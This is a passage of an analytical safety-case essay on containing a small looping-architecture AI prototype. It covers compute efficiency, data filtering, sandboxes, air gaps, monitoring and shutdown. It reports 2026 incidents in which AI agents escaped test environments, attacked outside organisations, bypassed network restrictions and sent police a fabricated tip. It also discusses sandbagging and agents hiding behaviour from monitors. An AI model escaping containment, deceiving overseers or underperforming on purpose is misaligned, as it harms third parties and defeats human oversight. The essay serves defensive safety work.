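Good elicitation during testing usually involves extra training, which the ban on learning after training forbids if read literally. In their illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues allow for extra training with a buffer of at least a tenth of the original compute. For the prototype, a tenth would be 10^21 operations. The simplest solution is to count that amount as part of the 10^22 operations and apply the ban to everything else.

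### A hundredfold gain in efficiency

Researchers often multiply a model's training operations by the efficiency of its design and call the result effective compute. If the looping design turns out to be 100 times as efficient as an ordinary transformer, the prototype's 10^22 operations would be equivalent to 10^24 in an ordinary transformer. The table compares both figures with estimates for known models, taken from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), *UberWeb* (2026) and the research institute Epoch AI.

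| Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a smaller version | 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, full version | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | not given | 5 × 10^26 |

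With no gain, the prototype belongs near the top of the table. With a hundredfold gain, it would be close to Qwen3-4B and Trinity Large. Both are recent, so they are a better guide than PaLM, which was trained on older data. They are also much more capable than the models at 10^22. On a Spanish version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing scores about 25%, *UberWeb* reports 30% for Llama-3.2-1B, 46% for DatologyAI 3B, 67% for Qwen3-4B and 77% for Trinity Large.

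Anyone can already download Qwen3-4B and Trinity Large. A hundredfold surprise would therefore give five staff members roughly what the public has had for months, and a thief would gain little by stealing the prototype. I think this is the best evidence for the second premise, because it doesn't require anyone to say exactly where dangerous capability begins.

The design would have to be 50,000 times as efficient to match Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run. That figure overstates the safety margin. Developers already restrict the leading models because they could help cause serious harm, so the threshold for such harm probably lies below those models. Nobody can state that threshold as a number of operations.

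Published results on looping don't suggest a hundredfold gain. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the looping model and the larger model used the same training compute. The looping model matched the larger one on reasoning but scored lower on average (46.7% against 50.2%), so looping reduced the number of parameters but not the number of training operations. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that perform the same number of layer computations per token but repeat a shared block one, two, four or eight times. The results don't all fall on a single curve, as they would if a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one. Kahn mentions larger savings of 50% to 90%, but these amount to only a twofold to tenfold gain.

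Chen and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of parameters that a looping model is effectively worth:

effective parameters = N + k₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/k₂))

N is the actual number of parameters, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and R is the number of passes. The constant k₁ sets the most that looping can add, and k₂ sets how quickly extra passes approach that ceiling. With one pass, the last part is zero and the model is worth its actual size. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the results with sixteen. Its typical error was less than a third that of a rival formula in which the benefit grows without limit. If the ceiling is real, the huge number of passes that fit into an hour matters much less than the prototype's opaque serial depth would suggest. But Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that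 the ceiling holds outside the range they tested, and sixteen passes is far fewer than 360,000. Their formula also describes their own way of looping, and the prototype's developer may have found a better one.

### Designs that improve faster with scale

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how a model's errors fall as it gets bigger. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The standard form is

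loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + c

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it reads more text. The last, c, is a floor that no amount of either can remove. If the developer always splits the budget between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of the total compute C, in proportion to 1/C^s. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line, and s is its slope.

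A new design can shift the line or change its slope. If the slope stays the same, the design saves the same proportion of compute at every size, and a small run measures the saving about as well as a large one. If the new slope is s′, the saving changes with size, in proportion to C^(s′/s − 1). Suppose s′ is 30% larger than s and the two designs perform equally at 10^18 operations. At 10^17, the new design is half as efficient as the old one, and a developer who tested it only at that size would be slightly disappointed. At 10^19 it is twice as efficient, and the advantage doubles with each further tenfold increase in compute, reaching a factor of 16 at 10^22.

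The transformer may have behaved like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

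That budget is almost exactly the prototype's, so a hundredfold gain is not an extreme assumption. An improvement as large as the transformer's would give the prototype the equivalent of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, just above PaLM's and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

The figure of 352 is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stop at about 10^17 operations for the LSTMs and 10^18 for the transformers, so the lines are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude without measurements. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They also found that steeper slopes are rare. The improvements to transformers since 2017 that they tested together barely changed the slope, and most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. An arbitrary new design is therefore likely to be a small improvement or none.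 The prototype isn't quite arbitrary, though, since the developer chose it in the hope that it would reason unusually well.

A developer can at least measure the slopes. For the prototype to match an ordinary transformer at 10^18 and be 100 times as efficient at 10^22, its slope would have to be 50% larger than the transformer's. Its advantage would then roughly triple with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who trained both designs at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 should see this advantage grow tenfold, which would be hard to miss if both were properly tuned.

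### How well small runs predict abilities

Predicting a larger model's performance from small ones depends mostly on tuning the small ones properly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

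This is a particular problem for an unfamiliar design. Thousands of people have tuned ordinary transformers, but only its developer has tuned the looping model, so an unfair comparison would make the prototype look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety case. The remedy takes relatively little compute at small scale. Lourie and colleagues calculate that when data grows in step with model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

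Even well-tuned runs can be extrapolated reliably only over a limited range of model sizes. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully by about a factor of ten in size, but beyond that, small differences between samples led to large disagreements about the floor, c. They illustrated the problem with the old question of whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range, should come before or after each main step. Putting them before was better at every size tested. If each design could have its own floor, the fitted curves implied that putting them after would eventually overtake it. If both designs shared a floor, the curves implied that it never would. The prediction for large models therefore depended on an assumption that the runs could not test.

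The loss is also only a proxy for what an approver cares about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) found that performance scales predictably on as few as 39% of tasks. Some abilities jump suddenly, some get worse before they improve, and a trend in one experimental setup may vanish in another.

They nonetheless rely on the more encouraging finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. If this held for looping models, the developer could train ordinary models on the same filtered text, find the one whose loss matched the prototype's, and test it with familiar methods. I doubt it holds well enough. The looping model that Chen and colleagues trained kept up with a larger one in reasoning but fell behind in knowledge, and a single loss figure probably wouldn't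 show this difference. The match is still worth making, as long as the developer treats it as a guide to the prototype's average ability and not as an upper limit on what it can do in its strongest areas.

### Limiting what the prototype knows

Some kinds of harm require specific knowledge, and a model can be good at reasoning without having it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes two weaknesses of filtering such knowledge out of the training data. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so heavy filtering makes a product much less useful to doctors and security engineers. A model may also work out what the developer removed by combining harmless pieces of what remains. The first weakness hardly affects the prototype, which has no customers, so its developer can remove far more than a company selling a chatbot would. The second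 is more serious than usual, because the looping design is meant to help the model reason better from the knowledge it has.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 were encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, without reducing the models' other abilities. The filtered models were highly resistant to relearning the material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The prototype's five staff therefore matter as much as the filter, since any of them could paste a textbook into the prompt.

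Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and in the largest it set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. If filtering for security and biology worked equally well, a prototype with 10^24 operations of effective compute overall would have only about 1.4 × 10^20 in those subjects, roughly the Chinchilla budget for an ordinary model of the same size. I would not put that number in a safety case, because medicine is largely a body of facts, while breaking into computers draws heavily on ordinary programming. Removing all programming would leave the developer unable to learn much about how the design reasons.

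In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), the researcher Jacob Cannell proposed a more radical limit, which is to raise and test AI agents inside simulated worlds that contain no information about ours. The inhabitants might live in something like a medieval society, with no computers and no concept of a simulation. An agent that has never encountered the idea of a computer has no reason to suspect that it is running on one, so it would find it hard to plan an escape or fake good behavior for its examiners. The researchers can watch how it treats the other inhabitants.

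The example prototype doesn't meet this standard. It learns from human text, and a filter that removes security manuals leaves plenty of novels and news reports about computers, laboratories and AI. The developer could train a first version only on puzzles and stories set in invented worlds, with made-up names, places and physics. That would show whether looping helps with reasoning, and it would make a stolen copy close to useless. But the developer would learn much less about how the design behaves after training on human text, which is half of what the developer wants to know. Somebody would also have to produce the puzzles and stories, and if a language model writes them, they may contain facts about the real world.

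### The disabled bacteria of the 1970s

Biologists faced a similar problem when they first moved genes between species. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, they recommended matching an experiment's containment to its estimated risk and making part of that containment biological, by using bacteria that could not survive in nature. The US National Institutes of Health's 1976 guidelines required biological containment for some experiments. For the first tier of specially weakened strains, they allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions.

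Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred the best-known strain, chi-1776. It needed diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that is scarce outside the laboratory, and thymine or a close relative to copy its DNA. Bile salts killed it, so it would do poorly in a human gut. Cells of an early version should have burst without diaminopimelic acid, but some survived by making a sticky coating of colanic acid. Curtiss had to add another mutation to stop them from making it.

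Biologists did not have to predict what a transplanted gene would do, because they relied on the weakness of the host. The limits on the prototype are likewise meant to make the system too weak to do much damage, whatever the new part does. But Curtiss could put his bacteria in a gut or a drain and count the survivors, which is how the flaw came to light, and the requirement specified a rate that could be measured. A file of weights does not depend on its surroundings in the same way, since a copy runs on any suitable computer, and nobody can count the times a model fails to cause a catastrophe. Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent of withholding a nutrient, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

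### When nobody knows how to get the best from a design

Once the developer tests the finished prototype, low scores become the main evidence for the inability argument. Critics can then raise the elicitation problem, which can be large. Meta's looping model solved 10.5% of the GSM8K problems with one pass and 41.5% with four, using the same weights. The number of passes was an obvious setting to vary, and the scores levelled off by the fifth pass, but a new design might have a setting that matters as much and that nobody has thought to try.

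The transformer's history supports the critics. Developers introduced the design in 2017. It could already support reasoning at length, but developers began to sell models trained to do this only in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training improved models about as much as using ten times the compute in the earlier stage of training would have.

Extra training on the test tasks is the usual defence, and Goemans and colleagues list ways it can fail. The examples may teach a method that doesn't suit the model, or an attacker may have better examples than the testers. The model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest guarding against this by checking whether the model fits the trend of its family, because hiding an ability from this kind of training would take a sudden jump in capability. The first looping model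 of its kind can be compared only with whatever smaller versions the developer has trained.

The reply to the critics is that estimates can be less precise when the margin is wide. Suppose the design is 100 times as efficient as a transformer and poor elicitation hides another factor of ten. The prototype would then have 10^25 operations of effective compute, a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Multiplying the two factors is probably cautious. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they measured a total gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. A time limit also helps. If the developer deletes the weights after twelve weeks and nobody has stolen them, an ability that takes the field seven years to discover is of little use to anyone.

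A narrow margin would not be enough under this treatment. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are well behind the leaders, sets low score ceilings on cheap benchmarks. Once a model exceeds a ceiling, the template calls for a full evaluation, and another each time effective compute grows fourfold. This is sensible for a familiar architecture, but the uncertainty about the prototype's efficiency is far larger than a factor of four, so the developer could not tell from the operation count when a new evaluation was due. The ceilings would be more useful, especially if the developer set them well below the scores of the public models at 10^24 operations and treated any score above them as a sign that the efficiency estimate was wrong.

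Average scores could still be misleading. Looping seems to help reasoning more than knowledge, and finding software flaws may depend more on reasoning. A prototype with the general knowledge of a 2020 model could therefore be much better than its average at finding the flaws that would help it get out. The low ceilings should apply to each ability separately, with the strictest ones on programming and planning.

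Having several limits gives less protection than it seems to, because some of them could fail together. A design that gets far more from each training operation would break the assumption behind the limit on training. It would also get more from each parameter and be better at reconstructing what the filter removed. A fourth limit of the same sort, such as fewer training tokens, would add little protection because the same efficiency would undermine it. Disconnecting the prototype from the network is a different sort of limit, since it doesn't depend on how efficiently the prototype learned.

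## Containment that does not rely on the system's good behaviour

Containment means technical and physical barriers that limit what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Disconnecting the example prototype from the network is a simple form of it. How well a barrier holds depends on how capable the system is. Removing the network cable stops nearly all attackers, but a software barrier stops them only up to some level of skill that nobody can state exactly.

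Containment is a security measure, which is one of several kinds of safeguard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes security measures, which limit what a model can access or affect, from alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and monitoring, which detects harmful actions so that staff can respond. Before a first run, the developer has no evidence of alignment, and monitoring helps only if somebody reacts in time.

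Access rules differ from barriers, such as locked doors, because they depend on people following them. If only five named staff are allowed to use the prototype, a sixth person can break that rule by borrowing a password. A safety case should state which of the prototype's limits are rules and which are barriers, since the two fail for different reasons and need different evidence.

### A test environment from the inside out

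A model is a file of numbers, and it affects the world only through the program that runs it. The innermost layer, the sandbox, lets that program open only certain files, start only certain other programs and use only a fixed share of the machine. The sandbox has little to withstand if the program only passes text in and out, but if the program also runs code that the model has written, the sandbox has to withstand whatever that code does.

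The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system, so code that escapes the sandbox is still not on the real machine. Virtual machines also have flaws. During a pause in training that began in September 2026, OpenAI's red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, escaped from several of them. The attackers were AI agents, models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. OpenAI reported the flaws and fixed them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

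The next layer is the network around the whole cluster of machines. In August, OpenAI adopted a rule that breaking into one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet. The cluster still needs some outside connections to operate and monitor the experiments, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept links for metrics, logging and authentication after its first incident, and that its red-team agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI probably kept these links because each had a sensible purpose.

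Physical separation, or an air gap, removes all such links. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap around the company's data centres would require research teams to work on site around the world. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, he doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

The example prototype is small enough to avoid most of that burden. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for a recent AI chip, 10^22 operations would take one chip about 290 days, or an eight-chip server about 36 days. The whole experiment could fit in one locked room. Training data would enter on a drive, and results would leave on paper or on a checked drive. Staff would have to go to the room to look at their results, which is inconvenient but not a serious objection.

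The outermost layer protects the weights against theft, mostly by people. The prototype's small size makes this harder. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up only 2 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 terabytes, so a company guarding them can restrict outgoing traffic enough that copying them would take weeks.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists measures that would also suit a small laboratory, including encrypting unreleased weights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. With five staff, the developer could split the decryption key so that no one person can open the file. The developer can keep its promise to delete the weights after twelve weeks only if it knows where every copy is. Training software usually saves intermediate versions automatically, and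 a backup system may copy those.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the Australian government on cybersecurity, recommends overlapping layers of security for AI agents (ASD, 2026). The number of layers matters less than whether one can fail without the others failing too. If one administrator's password controls the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network settings, anyone who gets that password can get past all three.

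### Checking a boundary instead of predicting an agent

Testers sometimes switch off safeguards to see what a system does without them. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes why this is riskier for an AI agent than for ordinary software. An agent that fails at a task may look for another tool, delegate part of the work or write a program to help itself, all within one run, whereas a conventional program does not invent a new strategy and try again. If the agent can't reach its goal in the intended way, getting out of the test environment may become useful to it.

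Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes nested containment. Testers may relax safeguards inside the inner sandbox, but the outer boundary stays fully active. If an agent leaves the inner sandbox, they can let it continue for a while and watch whether it looks for another route or recruits another agent. They stop the run if it could affect real people or systems, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

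The proposal relies on what Lu calls solve-verify asymmetry. Checking one safety condition usually doesn't require understanding a task as well as the agent does, although predicting how the agent will pursue the task may. A network rule can block the public internet without any information about the agent's plan, and a simple tool can check whether a process is still running. Conventional controls can therefore constrain a much more sophisticated system.

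Lu accepts that the asymmetry does not hold for every safety property, and the exception matters for containment. Engineers can easily check that a particular rule is in force, but it is much harder to check that no other route exists, because that claim covers everything they forgot. The second check is easier when the machine has fewer possible routes, which is a good reason to remove network hardware instead of configuring it carefully.

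Four patterns implement this idea. The first, diverse supervisors, is for judgments that need context, and has several people or AI systems assess an action before the controls allow it. In Lu's example, an agent uploads a message to a shared package service. The upload may be within its permissions, but it could also open a communication channel between agents that are supposed to work separately. One supervisor could check the permissions while another considers the effects on other systems. Supervisors take time and computing power, and they may share the same wrong information, so their agreement does not prove that an action is safe. The example prototype only produces text, so it needs little of this supervision. Two people who decide together whether an odd output may leave the room would do most of what the supervisors would do.

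An independent verifier checks that a control works, using records that the tested system can't alter. After a shutdown, for instance, it looks for programs that are still running, tasks that are still waiting and permissions that are still valid. A successful check covers only the conditions on its list, and any relevant change to the configuration requires a new check. This pattern suits the prototype best because most of the prototype's containment consists of simple facts about one machine that a second person can inspect.

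With silent monitoring, the testers record what the system does through a one-way channel and never feed their findings back to it, because an agent that learned of an alert might hide the behaviour that caused it. The agent may still guess that someone is watching, so the barriers must hold even if it behaves deceptively. For the prototype, the record would contain every input and output, the number of passes and the memory used, but not what the model was working out, because nobody can yet read the looping state.

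Coordinated shutdown deals with what an agent leaves behind when testers stop it. The agent may have delegated work, scheduled a task, saved instructions for later or even set up a program that starts when the agent becomes inactive. Lu's shutdown controller keeps a protected list of everything each agent has started. It first disables any programs that the agent's inactivity would trigger, then cancels the remaining work and withdraws the permissions, and the verifier checks the result. If the list is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. Shutdown may be unable to undo changes the agent has already made to another organisation's system or retrieve information it has sent out.

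If the prototype runs on one disconnected server, shutdown only requires cutting the power and then examining the disk. A scheduled job left on the disk could carry something over into the next run, so staff should start each run from a clean copy of the software.

### The people who read the output

An experiment is pointless if its barrier lets nothing out, but whatever comes out reaches people. Researchers debated this problem, usually called "AI boxing", long before language models. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy argued that testing a system at or above human level could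 also be dangerous, because it might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or convince its operators to do something dangerous. They set out what a secure container would require and found weaknesses in the available mechanisms.

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. It argues that early human-level systems would be clumsy enough to study behind ordinary computer security. It suggests letting no data in without human approval, and perhaps letting out only the results of tests fixed in advance. These limits would at least slow an extremely persuasive system's influence on people. The author also believes a gatekeeper could learn to resist a much cleverer opponent, and offers to play the gatekeeper in a role-playing game that forum members used to test this. Such games are weak evidence either way, because a human plays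 the AI.

A reader of the post made a more practical suggestion, that AI developers could make systems safer by leaving features out. The reader compared this to a nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb chiefly because it lacks the parts a bomb needs. The author agreed and extended the idea to procedures. If the project's rules contain no option to release the AI or give it more hardware, nobody can be talked into choosing that option.

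The example prototype's rules contain one such option, because reviewers may agree to keep the weights for longer than twelve weeks. A persuasive system could argue for that extension, so the reviewers should decide from test results and inspection records, without talking to the prototype.

On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Unlike that model, the prototype has no way to send messages, and its five readers know that its text comes from an untested machine, which the police presumably did not. The more likely danger with the prototype is that a researcher, for convenience, copies one of its programs to a networked laptop and runs it, which would carry the prototype's output across the air gap.

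The developer can leave little room for persuasion by limiting how much output people see from the prototype. Answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions with four options each contain at most 2,000 bits, equivalent to 250 characters of text, and software can reduce them to a single score before anyone looks. But the developer also wants to know what else the looping design does, which requires somebody to read free text. Two people could read it together on a machine that cannot copy files, under a rule that nobody runs code from the prototype or acts on its advice.

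Erasing the looping state after each run also makes it harder for the prototype to persuade anyone, because persuasion often takes weeks of conversation and the prototype would start every hour with no memory of the last. A billion-parameter model would probably be a poor judge of its readers too, but that is an inability argument and has all the weaknesses of one.

### What failed in 2026

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had removed the usual safety guardrails, so the sandbox mattered more. The boundary failed partly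 because many workloads shared research infrastructure. The agents compromised accounts at four services.

OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20. At the time, it closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay suggests that with this system, OpenAI would have had ample time to prevent the worst of the damage. It is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect future incidents, because the engineers who built it already knew about this one.

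The repairs disrupted OpenAI's research. The company stopped every run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided for each workload whether it could resume. It removed vulnerable shared services, isolated untrusted code more strongly and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic's incidents had a more mundane cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. But according to TechRadar's article, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, the test machines had live internet connections because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model in that position might attack a real company, believing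 it was part of the exercise. Similarly, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a Meta model under development that reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured something. A stronger barrier would not have helped in either case, because people wrongly believed that a barrier was already in place.

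OpenAI's next disclosed escape happened on September 20. A research model was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The consequence was minor, but the incident showed that a premise of OpenAI's safety case for this training was false. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, on the Indian news site India.com, reports that the company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It also reports that the model did this even though the training process had correctly penalised such behaviour.

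The premise about monitoring held up better, though not completely. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services through the same gap, and its monitors had underestimated the severity of some of these cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives one reason. Some assessments treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had already left the isolated environment.

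The time developers took to notice incidents varied enormously:

| Incident in 2026 | Outside party | Time until the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 18 | Australian government's Medicare statistics portal | 54 days |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | More than 30 hours after the escape |
| Anthropic, July 18 | Philadelphia police | 72 days |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A public chatbot | Up to 15 minutes |

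The June case involved an agent researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI found it on August 11 while reviewing past activity and told the Australian government on September 10. Detection has clearly improved, but the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and believes the real number is over 80. About half reached an outside party.

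After the September incident, OpenAI closed the gap at two independent levels, either of which should be enough alone. It abandoned the model involved and resumed frontier training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, teams of its strongest hacking models attacked the research environment. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified every fix.

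OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The models practise on stored web pages and applications, which the company calls an "offline world". OpenAI has also made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

### How quickly a run can stop

The September run should have stopped by itself, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

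In November, OpenAI introduced a central service called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identifier, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the traffic. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses all requests, which engineers call failing closed. Every research job that runs an agent also needs an approved safety case.

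The design is an improvement because it doesn't depend on the research program obeying an instruction to stop. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program may keep running after it has lost access to the model, a limit that Lu's pattern for shutdown accounts for. OpenAI has also not published independent measurements of how well the system performs.

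The 35 seconds also start only after somebody has decided to stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work. The whole sequence could take just over an hour. That would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, but a single message can leave a computer in well under a second, so only the barrier can prevent the first contact, while a stop mechanism limits the harm that follows an escape.

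OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the written reasoning and tool use. The developer of the example prototype has no detectors trained on a looping state, so it couldn't simply copy this system. A mechanical timer that cuts the power after an hour would be a better investment, because it costs almost nothing and works the same way whatever the model is doing.

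### Official guidance

On October 16, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Security Agency, and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

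The agencies' central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. It differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that the AI system is the source rather than the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies also define near misses and tell developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. The same assumption is sensible in a safety case, because developers then have to explain what happens after a barrier fails.

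The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives more detail. Any network access an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations, and where possible operators should use each machine once and then discard its contents. They should watch closely for ways to copy the weights or run the model without monitoring. They can also plant "canaries", harmless markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The shutdown policy should cover a failed monitor as well as an escaped agent. Before restarting, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work.

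The agencies' definition of a control incident is too narrow for the prototype. It excludes cases where an agent acts on malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. By the same reasoning, it would exclude a case where a member of staff deliberately asked the prototype for help with an attack. The developer's own plan needs a wider definition that includes misuse by the five people with access.

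Lu points to an Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publication on securing AI testing environments, and ASD's July advice recommends isolating agents and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows. In November, the Australian government announced that it would make security controls mandatory at every stage of frontier AI development. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models available, which would almost certainly exclude a model with a billion parameters. On September 21, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Lu describes it as a study of how misaligned behaviour and weaknesses in the surrounding systems combined to cause the harm.

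### A weak system with no network

The agents that escaped from OpenAI were among the best hackers any laboratory had built. They could run code, many of them worked at once, and their machines had some connection to the outside. The example prototype is far less capable and has no tools or outside connection, so the number of escapes in 2026 does not indicate how likely it is to escape. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The prototype has no connected services, so isolating its machine is enough to stop it from acting over a network.

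The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are more relevant, because they began with people who were wrong about what was connected, and that mistake is just as easy to make with a small model. "No network" is therefore a claim that needs evidence. Before the first run, somebody who didn't build the server should check it for cables, wireless hardware and the separate remote-management port that many servers have. That person should then try to send a message out and watch for it at the receiving end, because a request can leave the building even if no answer comes back, as OpenAI's misread alerts show. The inspection needs repeating whenever anyone moves or repairs the machine, or connects it to the company's logging system.

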